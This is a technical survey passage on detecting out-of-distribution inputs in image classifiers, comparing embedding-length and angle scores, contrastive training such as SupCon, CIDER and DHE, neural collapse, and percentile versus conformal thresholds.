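*GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) measured embeddings in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With the average of all the classes as the origin, near-OOD embeddings were 16% shorter than those of training images, and far-OOD embeddings were 24% shorter. The angle to the nearest class mean, calculated from the average cosine, was about 17 degrees for training images, 44 for near-OOD inputs and 46 for far-OOD inputs. Here, length distinguished the two kinds of OOD input better than the angle did.

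Abrahao also tested outlier exposure, which adds real OOD images to training. Images close to a known class helped most. Training with the 13,035 images whose cosine to a class mean was above 0.85 raised near-OOD AUROC from 88.0% to 94.5%, slightly more than training with all 29,850. Images with cosines between 0.5 and 0.7 raised it only to 88.8%, but there were only 1,289 of these, so sample size may explain part of the difference.

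GEODE tries to create a similar gap in length without real OOD images. It builds artificial embeddings $h_j$ by shuffling each coordinate across a batch, so that one artificial embedding mixes coordinates from many images. It then trains with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{B'} \sum_{j=1}^{B'} \big(\|h_j\| - \alpha s_j^2 r\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \max(0,\, r - \|z_i\|)^2$$

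$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $r$ is a running average of ID lengths, and $s_j$ is the largest cosine between $h_j$ and a class mean. $B$ and $B'$ are the numbers of real and artificial embeddings. The second term shortens artificial embeddings, and the third lengthens ID embeddings that are shorter than average. With $r = 6$ and the default $\alpha = 0.2$, the target length is 0.97 for an artificial embedding with a cosine of 0.9 and 0.012 for one with a cosine of 0.1. The target depends on the angle because shrinking every artificial embedding to zero made scores based on length or Euclidean distance useless.

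The table compares near-OOD AUROC for ordinary training and GEODE. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits.

| ID data and training | Softmax | Energy | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10, GEODE | 90.3% | 92.3% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 81.7% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100, GEODE | 81.9% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
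| ImageNet-200, ordinary | 83.3% | 82.5% | 80.4% |
| ImageNet-200, GEODE | 82.3% | 81.6% | 80.6% |

The clear gains are on CIFAR-10 and in scores computed from logits. On CIFAR-100, where both networks trained for 400 epochs, the gains are about as small as the variation between runs. Abrahao dropped the third term there because it made detection much worse, and attributes the weaker results to weaker neural collapse when there are many classes. GEODE also did poorly on a vision transformer, with an AUROC of 67.9%. Transformers usually apply layer normalization before the classifier, which makes all embeddings nearly the same length. This transformer also classified only 74% of ID images correctly, so normalization may not be the only cause.

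### An angle depends on the origin

Abrahao's gap in length shrinks when length is measured from the coordinate origin instead of the overall average. Near-OOD embeddings in the ordinary network were then only 5% shorter than ID embeddings (5.93 against 6.25).

Angles also depend on the choice of origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart when seen from the origin. From (−10, −10), they lie in the directions (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 220/221, so the angle is about 5.5 degrees. The distance between the points is still 1.41.

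A large component shared by all embeddings can make the angles between them small. Suppose the average of all training embeddings, $m$, has length 3, and two embeddings differ from it by vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to $m$ and to each other. The cosine between the two embeddings is $9/(9+1) = 0.9$, an angle of 26 degrees. Subtracting $m$ from both, known as centring, makes the angle 90 degrees. Embeddings without negative coordinates usually have a large common component, because their average can't be close to zero unless the embeddings themselves are.

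Centring can also remove useful information. Suppose the overall mean $m$ has length 3, the "cat" centroid deviates from it by (1, 0), and two inputs deviate by (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0), all perpendicular to $m$. Before centring, the inputs lie 5.7 and 12.7 degrees from the centroid, so the second looks less like a cat. After centring, they lie 18 and 0 degrees away, so the second appears to match the class perfectly. Yet the second input is close to $m$ and has only weak cat features, as an OOD input might. When $m$ is large relative to the deviations, the uncentred angle behaves much like a distance between them, so it partly reflects their lengths. The centred angle does not, so a detector that uses it must measure length separately to keep this information.

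*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) proposes a score, NCI, that combines the embedding's distance from the coordinate origin with the angle between the centred embedding and the predicted class's weight vector. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that OOD embeddings gather near a single point, and it scores each input only by its distance from that point.

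### Angles to decision boundaries

Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, centre the embeddings but measure angles to decision boundaries instead of centroids. The boundary between two classes is the set of embeddings that give them equal logits. The method, ORA, works as follows:

1. Average all training embeddings to get $m$.
2. Find the predicted class $\hat y$ of a new input with embedding $z$.
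3. For every other class $y$, project $z$ onto the boundary between $\hat y$ and $y$:

$$z_y = z - \frac{(w_{\hat y} - w_y) \cdot z + b_{\hat y} - b_y}{\|w_{\hat y} - w_y\|^2}\,(w_{\hat y} - w_y)$$

4. Measure the angle between $z$ and $z_y$ as seen from $m$, and keep the largest:

$$S(x) = \max_{y \neq \hat y} \arccos \frac{(z - m) \cdot (z_y - m)}{\|z - m\|\,\|z_y - m\|}$$

Unlike with the angle to a centroid, a large angle here means that the input is familiar. Suppose two classes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no biases, so the boundary is the diagonal, and let $m$ be (2, 2). An input at (4, 1) projects onto (2.5, 2.5), which gives an angle of 72 degrees. An input at (3.5, 2.5) projects onto (3, 3), which gives an angle of only 27 degrees, so it is more suspicious.

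Demirel and colleagues tested nine ImageNet classifiers on four far-OOD datasets covering plants and animals, scenes, and textures. The table gives average FPR95, as usually defined. Networks labeled "pretrained" were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

| Classifier | Softmax | Nearest neighbour | Cosine to centroids | ORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 63.5% | 47.4% | 49.4% | 34.9% |
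| ConvNeXt, pretrained | 45.6% | 77.2% | 35.5% | 29.5% |
| Swin | 62.0% | 53.8% | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| Swin, pretrained | 46.2% | 51.3% | 33.9% | 35.1% |
| DeiT | 57.5% | 71.3% | 61.6% | 54.2% |
| DeiT, pretrained | 57.5% | 44.2% | 39.1% | 37.8% |
| EVA | 43.8% | 34.2% | 27.7% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 54.0% | 45.5% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 50.1% | 38.5% | 31.6% | 25.0% |
| Average | 54.8% | 52.4% | 41.5% | 38.3% |

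ORA has the lowest average FPR95 of the 13 scores tested. According to the paper's abstract, it was best on five classifiers and in the top three on all nine, but the full results show it best on four and fifth on Swin and EVA. The plain cosine to class centroids came second on average and beat ORA on three classifiers. Nearly half of ORA's 3.2-point lead over the cosine comes from ConvNeXt. Its lead on the ordinary ResNet-50 is also doubtful, because the paper elsewhere reports ORA's FPR95 on that network as 44.6% and 49.3%, and the higher figure would put it behind the cosine.

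The SupCon result is stronger, with ORA leading the cosine by 6.5 points. ORA also worked well on CLIP, a model trained contrastively on images and captions. Its FPR95 was 23.9% with a classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings and 25.9% with boundaries derived from the class names. The relative Mahalanobis distance had a slightly lower FPR95, at 22.6%. On two near-OOD sets, ORA's average FPR95 ranged from 57% to 77% across the nine classifiers, and Demirel and colleagues acknowledge that methods using class centroids tend to work better there.

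They also tried other reference points on the SupCon ResNet-50. Measuring from the mean of the predicted class raised FPR95 to 43.0%. But the mean of one arbitrarily chosen class gave 24.8%, slightly better than the overall mean, so the overall mean isn't the only suitable choice. The comparison leaves out the coordinate origin, so it doesn't show how much centring contributed.

### Choosing by training loss and layer

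Length should help most at a layer whose vectors the training loss rescales, because the argument about perpendicular gradients applies there. In a contrastive network, this is usually the projection head's output, which CSI uses. In a classifier trained on cosines, it is the penultimate layer. Centring should matter little after a contrastive projection head if training has spread the vectors around the whole sphere, because their average is then close to zero.

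Centring should matter more before the projection head, because embeddings there often have no negative coordinates. Using length at that layer is risky unless the network rescales those vectors during training. NCI accepted 96.0% of OOD inputs on the SupCon ResNet-50 and 36% to 63% on the other eight classifiers. Scoring by the largest logit, which also grows with length, accepted 97.6% on the SupCon network. Müller and Hein's unscaled Mahalanobis distance was also close to chance on a SupCon network. Misleading lengths are a likely cause of all three results, although none of these comparisons isolates their effect.

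For an ordinary softmax classifier, centring should widen the angles between classes, but how much length helps depends on the network and the kind of OOD input. After layer normalization, length carries almost no information. An operator without real OOD data can rotate ID images by 90 degrees, as Noh and colleagues did to select layers, and check whether using length or centring helps to separate the rotated images from the originals. Rotated images are only a rough substitute for new classes, and the test fails if the network has learned to ignore rotation.

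## Whether contrastive training produces the clusters the score assumes

The centroid-angle score works best when each class forms one tight, round cluster and the clusters are about equally tight and far apart. In theory, SupCon training leads to this arrangement. Real networks don't fully reach it, and the tightness of the known classes is a poor predictor of how well a detector works.

### The best possible arrangement

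Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out which arrangement of embeddings gives the lowest possible SupCon loss. Every class shrinks to a single point on the sphere, and the points form a regular simplex, a generalized equilateral triangle whose corners are all equally far from each other. The corners $\zeta_1, \dots, \zeta_C$ add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine $c$, so

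$$0 = \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{C} \zeta_i\Big\|^2 = C + C(C-1)\,c, \qquad c = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

With two classes, the centroids end up pointing in opposite directions. With ten, each pair of centroids has a cosine of −1/9, an angle of 96 degrees, and with a hundred, each pair is 90.6 degrees apart.

Intuitively, a loss that pulls a class together should shrink it to a point. It is less obvious that the loss should also spread the classes evenly, because it compares views within a batch, and the best arrangement for one batch depends on how many members of each class it contains. Graf and colleagues summed the loss over all possible batches and found a lower limit that the embeddings reach only when each class collapses to a point and those points form a regular simplex. As a check, they minimized the loss for 12 points in three classes that could move freely on a circle. The loss settled at 12.12016,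 compared with a theoretical minimum of 12.12015.

The proof requires equally common classes and at least $C-1$ embedding dimensions for $C$ classes. A projection head with 128 outputs can spread at most 129 classes evenly, so the result doesn't cover the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K with a head of that size. The proof also assumes that the encoder can place every training image anywhere on the sphere. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) makes the same assumption and calls such an encoder "infinitely powerful". *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that a related supervised loss has the same optimum, again over all possible encoders.

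Graf and colleagues also trained real networks, applying the loss to the encoder's 512 outputs without a projection head. Classes were tighter and closer to the simplex than after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, however, the class averages could not be more than 90 degrees apart, because this encoder's outputs are never negative. That is six degrees less than in the simplex, a difference that hardly matters for detection.

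A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only training images and doesn't depend on what they show. If someone shuffled the labels, the optimum would be the same ten points, each with a mixture of cats, trucks and frogs. So reaching the optimum doesn't guarantee that a new cat lands near the "cat" point, or that a fox lands far from it.

In practice, SupCon training does resist fitting shuffled labels. As Graf and colleagues randomized more labels, the time SupCon needed to fit the training set grew faster than linearly, while the time for ordinary training grew roughly linearly. This suggests that SupCon encoders rely on features that members of a class share, which helps with new cats but helps less with foxes, since foxes have many of the same features.

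### Neural collapse in ordinary classifiers

Ordinary classifiers tend towards a similar arrangement late in training. Papyan and colleagues described this neural collapse in 2020. In its complete form, it has four parts:

1. The embeddings of each class shrink to their average.
2. Measured from the overall average, the class averages form a regular simplex.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class points the same way as the class average.
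4. The biases become equal.

The classifier then gives every input the label of the nearest class average. Graf and colleagues proved that the collapsed simplex is also the optimum of ordinary training if embedding length is limited. Contrastive and ordinary training therefore differ mainly in how close they get to that optimum.

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured this clustering on training images in *Neural Collapse by Design*. They argue that ordinary training falls short because a network can lower its loss by lengthening embeddings or weights without improving any angle. They also tested NormFace, an older loss that prevents this by applying softmax to cosines.

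To measure how evenly the class averages spread, they used the effective rank. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the covariance matrix of the class averages, and $p_i$ is each one's share of their total, then

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

For a perfect simplex, $C-1$ of the values are equal and the rest are zero, so the effective rank is $C-1$. The table also gives their measure of misalignment within classes, which is zero when every class has shrunk to a point.

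| Training | Effective rank, CIFAR-10 (best 9) | Effective rank, CIFAR-100 (best 99) | Misalignment, CIFAR-10 | Misalignment, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.6 | 57.1 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| SupCon | 9.0 | 66.7 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| NormFace | 9.0 | 96.2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

SupCon produces much tighter classes than ordinary training on both datasets. It also spreads ten classes almost perfectly, but a hundred classes are far from a perfect spread. NormFace comes much closer to one on CIFAR-100 without comparing training images with each other, so contrastive training isn't the only way to get such clusters, and it isn't always the best.

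SupCon's clusters form at the output of the projection head, which practitioners usually discard. Koromilas and colleagues kept the head and labelled images by the nearest class average. On three of four datasets, this was as accurate as training a new classifier (73.9% on CIFAR-100 either way). On the fourth, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, it was two percentage points more accurate. Angles to centroids are therefore enough to classify images from known classes after SupCon training, but these tests included no images from unknown classes.

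### CIDER's two losses

The SupCon optimum already spreads the classes evenly, so a separate loss for spreading them might seem unnecessary. Ming and colleagues added one in CIDER because they found that SupCon training left too little room between classes. Their first loss, for compactness, pulls each embedding $z_i$ towards the prototype of its class, $\mu_{c(i)}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot \mu_{c(i)} / \tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_i \cdot \mu_j / \tau}}$$

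This has the same form as NormFace, with prototypes in place of learned weight vectors. After each batch, CIDER moves the prototypes slightly towards the new embeddings of their class and rescales them to length one. The second loss, for dispersion, pushes the prototypes apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{\log A_1 + \dots + \log A_C}{C}$$

Here $A_c$ is the average of $e^{\mu_c \cdot \mu_k / \tau}$ over all other classes $k$. At the usual temperature of 0.1, the term for two prototypes 60 degrees apart is $e^5$, or about 148, while the term for two at right angles is 1. Minimizing the loss therefore mostly pushes the closest pairs apart. The loss is zero if all prototypes are at right angles and −1.11 for ten classes in a perfect simplex. CIDER minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + 2\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$.

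Ming and colleagues compared the resulting angles on CIFAR-10 test images. The last column is the average over five OOD sets.

| Training | Between classes | Within classes | Gap between ID and OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67° | 25° | 12° |
| SupCon | 75° | 22° | 30° |
| CIDER | 88° | 21° | 43° |

By the paper's formula, the 30 degrees for SupCon is how much further OOD inputs lie from the nearest prototype than ID inputs do, on average, although the introduction describes it as the average angle between ID and OOD data. The average OOD input is therefore about 52 degrees from the nearest SupCon prototype and 64 degrees from the nearest CIDER prototype. Random directions in 128 dimensions would be about 82 degrees away. The gap between OOD and ID angles directly measures how well the centroid-angle score separates the two groups on average, but AUROC also depends on how much the angles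 vary. The gap is smallest for CIFAR-100, the OOD set most similar to CIFAR-10, at 7 degrees after ordinary training, 24 after SupCon and 31 after CIDER.

SupCon's average angle of 75 degrees is 21 degrees below the optimum, so its embeddings share a large common component. The average of the ten prototypes has a length of 0.57, compared with 0.37 for CIDER and zero for a perfect simplex. After SupCon training, the choice of origin can therefore matter even at the output of the projection head.

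From ordinary training to SupCon, classes became only 2 or 3 degrees tighter, while the gap grew by 18 degrees. From SupCon to CIDER, classes became less than 1 degree tighter, while the gap grew by another 13 degrees. Tighter classes can hardly explain such large increases. Greater distance between classes is a more plausible explanation, especially for the second step, but three networks are too few to establish the cause.

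#### What the dispersion loss adds

Ming and colleagues tested each loss separately on CIFAR-100. With the dispersion loss alone, the network's classification accuracy was 2%, because nothing in the training linked images to their prototypes. The table compares the AUROC of the other two versions, using nearest-neighbour distance as the score.

| OOD set | Compactness only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
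| House-number digits | 91.3% | 95.2% |
| LSUN scenes | 85.8% | 96.3% |
| iSUN scenes | 84.5% | 83.0% |
| Textures | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Places365 scenes | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| Average | 85.7% | 87.7% |

The dispersion loss raised the average by two points but lowered AUROC on Places365 by six. The average gain came entirely from LSUN; on the other datasets, the loss lowered the average slightly, from 85.7% to 85.5%.

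The Places365 figure for compactness alone, 79.63%, matches CIDER's FPR95 on that set elsewhere in the paper, so it may be a copying error. The drop is probably real anyway, because SupCon encoders reached 77.6% and 79.9% on Places365 with two different scores. Pushing known classes apart doesn't determine where unfamiliar images go, and any scenes that share features with one particular class may well move with it.

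### Fixing the prototypes before training

CIDER adjusts its prototypes throughout training and may leave them unevenly spaced. Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid this with a method called DHE, which first spreads the prototypes out using a loss that is lowest when every pair has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. DHE then freezes the prototypes and trains the encoder with a loss of the same form as CIDER's compactness loss.

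Zou and colleagues support the method with two theorems. According to the first, the share of OOD inputs that a distance-based detector accepts is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{average distance from class members to their prototype}}{\text{average distance between prototypes}}$$

This is too strong as a general claim, because neither distance involves the OOD embeddings. No matter how small the ratio is, a detector would accept an OOD input that landed exactly on a prototype. The theorem needs an assumption about where OOD inputs fall, which is the main thing a detector's designer doesn't know.

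The second theorem gives an upper limit for the total squared distance between prototypes:

$$\sum_{i<j} \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2 = C^2 - \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{C} \mu_i\Big\|^2 \leq C^2$$

Any arrangement whose prototypes add up to zero reaches this limit, so Zou and colleagues are wrong to state that only the simplex does. With four classes, two prototypes could coincide at one pole and two at the opposite pole, and the total would still be 16. The mistake doesn't affect their method, because its loss sets a target for each pair, which rules out such arrangements.

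With nearest-neighbour distance as the score, DHE had an FPR95 of 43.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 48.9% for CIDER. This difference is smaller than the spread of CIDER's results across papers. AUROC was nearly the same, at 87.8% for DHE and 87.4% for CIDER. DHE more clearly reduced training time. An epoch took 50 seconds, compared with 131 for CIDER, because DHE no longer updates its prototypes.

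An exact simplex also spaces classes equally, however similar they are. Leopards end up as far from tigers as from trucks, although recognizing the two cats requires many of the same features. Zou and colleagues' OOD sets for CIFAR-100 contained digits, textures and scenes, so their results don't show whether equal spacing helps or hurts the detection of animals from unseen classes.

### Where contrastive training has no advantage

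In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary, SupCon and self-supervised training on CIFAR images. They measured how much further the members of a class lie from the nearest other class than from each other. On CIFAR-10, SupCon classes separated fastest and furthest, and ordinary training also produced fairly distinct clusters. Self-supervised classes overlapped heavily, as one would expect from the loss. Cats and dogs were the least distinct classes under every kind of training.

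Even the SupCon clusters differed in spread. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from each cluster's centre that takes in 95% of the cluster. The largest was almost 2.5 times the smallest. If the smallest cluster reached 20 degrees from its centre, the largest would reach about 32. In the von Mises-Fisher model, the clusters' concentrations would differ by a factor of about 2.5, whereas the centroid-angle score assumes they are equal. Yet separate thresholds for each cluster usually gave a slightly lower AUROC than one shared threshold. A separate threshold accepts inputs farther from the centre of a loose cluster, and these can include OOD inputs.

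The best training method depended on the task, and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, self-supervised training did best when the detector treated all ID images as one cluster and used the Mahalanobis distance. With the datasets swapped, ordinary training with the cosine to class averages beat every contrastive combination. Ordinary training with this cosine is essentially the centroid-angle score on an ordinary classifier, so on this near-OOD task the score worked best without the contrastive training that was supposed to suit it.

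#### Directions of high variance

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, found that the result also depends on the score. They tested two scores on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Kernel density estimation places a small bump at every training embedding and adds up the bumps at the new input, without using labels. Their Mahalanobis distance uses a separate covariance matrix for each class. SupCon had a higher AUROC than ordinary training on 5 of the 16 pairs with kernel density estimation and on 14 with the Mahalanobis distance.

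They attribute this to contrastive embeddings varying strongly in many directions. A score that treats all directions alike can then fail to distinguish an OOD input from ordinary variation, while a score that accounts for each class's shape can use that shape to separate the two. They measured how evenly the variance spreads over the embedding's directions, and contrastive encoders generally had more high-variance directions than ordinary encoders, except for SupCon on CIFAR-100. Because they pooled all classes, the measure mixes variation within classes with distances between them, so it isn't direct evidence that individual clusters are stretched.

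This is a problem for the centroid-angle score, which also ignores the direction in which an embedding deviates from its class centroid. But the evidence conflicts. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that the cosine always beat the Mahalanobis distance when each class formed one cluster, and the cosine also did slightly better with Müller and Hein's SupCon encoder for ImageNet.

Keshtmand and colleagues also found that OOD inputs tended to land near the least distinctive classes, those whose embeddings were distributed most like the dataset as a whole. An average distance between classes can't show which classes have this weakness.

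Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry later introduced a third score in *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning* (2024). It checks whether an input and its ten nearest neighbours deviate from a class by a typical amount in each direction, so deviating too little also counts as suspicious. The table combines AUROC figures from their two papers, with CIFAR-100 as ID data.

| Score | Digits, ordinary | Digits, SupCon | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, SupCon |
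|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 85.3% | 82.8% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 85.8% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| Typicality | 47.3% | 89.8% | 46.0% | 75.5% |

SupCon seems essential with the typicality score, but with the other two scores it is slightly worse than ordinary training on digits and slightly better on CIFAR-10. The typicality score also takes its neighbours from the other test inputs, which a detector handling one input at a time would not have.

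### Why tighter clusters need not improve detection

Training that tightens the ID clusters can make the detector worse if it also moves OOD inputs closer to a centroid. Suppose 95% of cats lie within 30 degrees of their centroid and foxes lie about 45 degrees away. A threshold of 30 degrees accepts 95% of cats and catches most foxes. Further training then halves the spread of the cats to 15 degrees by discarding every feature except fur, whiskers and pointed ears. Foxes have all of these, so they might now lie only 12 degrees from the centroid, and a threshold of 15 degrees would miss most of them.

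The loss doesn't reward the network for keeping details that separate cats from foxes, because no training label depends on them. Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge the related concern that collapsed embeddings may be poor at distinguishing finer classes within a broad one. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives training settings that preserve some variation within each class to avoid complete collapse.

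Direct tests disagree on whether tighter clusters improve OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, an added penalty that makes classes more compact, harmed detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that strengthening neural collapse improved detection, while weakening it helped the network generalize to new data.

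Researchers disagree about what a 2022 study by Haas and colleagues found. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as evidence that nearly collapsed embeddings make OOD inputs harder to separate, and that rescaling embeddings to length one partly fixes this. *Don't Collapse Your Features* cites it as showing that rescaling makes collapse happen earlier and improves detection. Rescaling also removes differences in length, so better detection after rescaling isn't necessarily due to collapse.

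### Pulling test embeddings towards their class

Wang and Xiao studied whether moving a test input's embedding towards the known classes makes ID and OOD inputs easier to tell apart. Their method treats training embeddings as attractors, moves the test embedding towards them in small steps, and keeps the highest class score it reaches along the way. This means no input's score can fall, but OOD scores rise too. If an ID input's score goes from 0.70 to 0.74 and an OOD input's from 0.65 to 0.78, the OOD input now wrongly looks more familiar than the ID input.

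AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs. Without ties, the change in AUROC is therefore

$$\Delta\text{AUROC} = P(\text{wrong pair becomes right}) - P(\text{right pair becomes wrong})$$

They tried two rules, one that pulls the embedding towards many classes at once and one that pulls it only towards the class that currently fits best. They used part of the ImageNet-1K validation data to choose the second rule with five steps, then applied it unchanged to the rest of that data and to three other benchmarks. The table gives AUROC on validation images.

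| ID data | No movement | Towards many classes | Towards the best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 71.8% | 66.0% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3% | 85.4% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.1% | 86.7% | 87.5% |

The tuned rule gained 1.1 points on ImageNet-1K but lost 1.4, 0.4 and 0.6 points on the other three benchmarks, with losses on all three networks tested for each. The losses can't be due to inputs being pulled into the wrong class, because the best-fitting class stayed the same in all 20,205 paths that Wang and Xiao checked. Pulling inputs towards many classes helped on both CIFAR datasets but lost almost six points on ImageNet-1K.

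A small change in scores can affect AUROC only through pairs of ID and OOD inputs with nearly equal scores, since only those pairs can switch order. Wang and Xiao tested this with a different adjustment, a slight push away from the nearest centroid. For the 5% of pairs with the closest scores, they calculated whether the push would lower the OOD score or the ID score more. This correctly predicted whether AUROC would rise or fall in 14 of 15 runs. The same calculation over all pairs predicted the wrong direction on all three benchmarks to which they transferred the adjustment. The changes in AUROC were tiny, at most about 0.2 points on average for any network.

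These experiments moved embeddings after training. The classifier stayed fixed, and none of the encoders was trained with SupCon or CIDER. Training with a different loss can teach a network new features that separate foxes from cats, which moving finished embeddings can't do. The worse results on three benchmarks are therefore no evidence that contrastive training fails. The pair-counting formula still applies to any two scores, including scores from two differently trained encoders. An encoder with tighter ID classes improves AUROC only if it corrects the order of more pairs than it newly misorders, and measuring the spread of the ID classes alone can't show whether it does.

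## What a percentile threshold guarantees

Operators commonly measure the angle between each known in-distribution example and its nearest centroid, then flag any new input whose angle exceeds the 95th percentile of these angles. This threshold controls how often the detector flags in-distribution inputs, but not how often it misses out-of-distribution ones.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose an operator sorts the angles of 1,000 ID images and the 950th is 31 degrees. A threshold of 31 degrees accepts 950 of them and flags 50. About 5% of new ID images from the same source should also exceed the threshold.

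This calculation uses no OOD images. The false-alarm rate is 5% wherever the foxes lie, but the detector catches most of them if most are 45 degrees from the nearest centroid and misses most of them if most are at 25 degrees.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) shows how much the miss rate can vary at a fixed false-alarm rate. It tests two detectors on CIFAR-10, with each threshold set to flag 5% of ID images. ODIN (Liang et al., 2017) adjusts the softmax probability, and SNGP uses a network designed to preserve distances between inputs. The table gives the share of OOD images each detector missed.

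| OOD set | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| LSUN scenes | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| House-number digits | 50.9% | 5.0% |

Detection rates vary just as widely for contrastive detectors. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) reports results for CSI with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and a 5% false-alarm rate. CSI detected 98.6% of house-number digits but only 45.3% of CIFAR-100 images, although its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 86.3%. The labelled version, which adds SupCon training and scores by softmax, detected 91.9% of the digits and 59.8% of the CIFAR-100 images.

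### Why training angles are too small

Setting the threshold from the training set's angles is convenient but makes it too strict, because training examples lie closer to their centroids than new ID inputs do. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes a nearest-neighbour detector that also sets its threshold from training examples, accepting 95% to 99% of them.

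Part of the difference comes from the centroid, because each training example contributes to its own class average. If a class has $n$ examples and its members have an average squared distance of $\sigma^2$ from the true centre, the expected squared distances from the estimated average are

$$\sigma^2\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big) \ \text{for a training example}, \qquad \sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\Big) \ \text{for a new one}$$

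The training figure is 15% smaller with 12 images per class but only 0.04% smaller with the 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class, so this effect hardly matters for large classes.

The encoder usually matters more. Contrastive training pulls the training images of each class together over many epochs, but new images don't go through this process. In the extreme case of complete neural collapse, every training image sits exactly on its class centroid. The 95th percentile of their angles is then zero degrees, and the detector flags nearly every new input.

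Measured examples are scarce. The closest comes from *Whetstones* (2026), which tests a malware detector at several percentile thresholds. The table compares the nominal false-alarm rate with the measured rate on benign data.

| Percentile | Nominal rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5% | 26.9% |
| 97th | 3% | 16.4% |
| 99th | 1% | 6.9% |
| 99.5th | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 0.7% |

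The measured rates are five to eight times the nominal ones. Overfitting could explain the gap, but so could differences between the computers that supplied the data. *Calibrating Black Box Classification Models through the Thresholding Method* (2017) describes overfitting in ordinary classification. Training errors alone gave little control over the error rate because they were too low, and held-out data revealed the overfitting.

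Checking a threshold on the data used to set it doesn't show whether the detector works. Salhab and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of ID distances and used it only to measure accuracy on ID data. If they used the same images to set the threshold and to measure accuracy, the accuracy is 95% by construction, however poor the detector is.

### The conformal threshold

The remedy is to set the threshold on a calibration set of ID examples that were not used to train the encoder or compute the centroids. *MahaVar* (2026) describes a threshold that accepts 95% of an ID validation set as typical. But even this percentile is slightly too low when the calibration set is small.

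Suppose the operator has 20 calibration angles and wants at most 10% false alarms. The operator should use the 19th smallest angle as the threshold. The 20 angles divide the range of possible angles into 21 gaps, and a new ID angle is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two gaps lie above the 19th angle, so the false-alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. Choosing the 18th angle because 18 is 90% of 20 would leave three gaps above the threshold and raise the rate to 3/21, or 14.3%.

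This is an application of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into decisions with known error rates. For $n$ calibration angles and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest angle, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this rule to set the OOD threshold for a robot. The guarantee for a new ID angle is

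$$P(\theta_{\text{new}} > \theta_{(k)}) \leq \alpha$$

A 5% target needs at least 19 calibration examples. With exactly 19, the threshold is the largest angle. If there were 18, the threshold would be the 19th smallest angle, which doesn't exist.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value for each new input:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration angles at least as large as } \theta(x)}{n+1}$$

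The detector flags the input if $p(x) \leq \alpha$. With $\alpha$ set to 10%, if only one of the 20 calibration angles is larger than the input's, the p-value is 2/21 and the detector flags the input. If two are larger, the p-value is 3/21 and the detector accepts it. Unlike an angle in degrees, a p-value means the same thing for every encoder and score.

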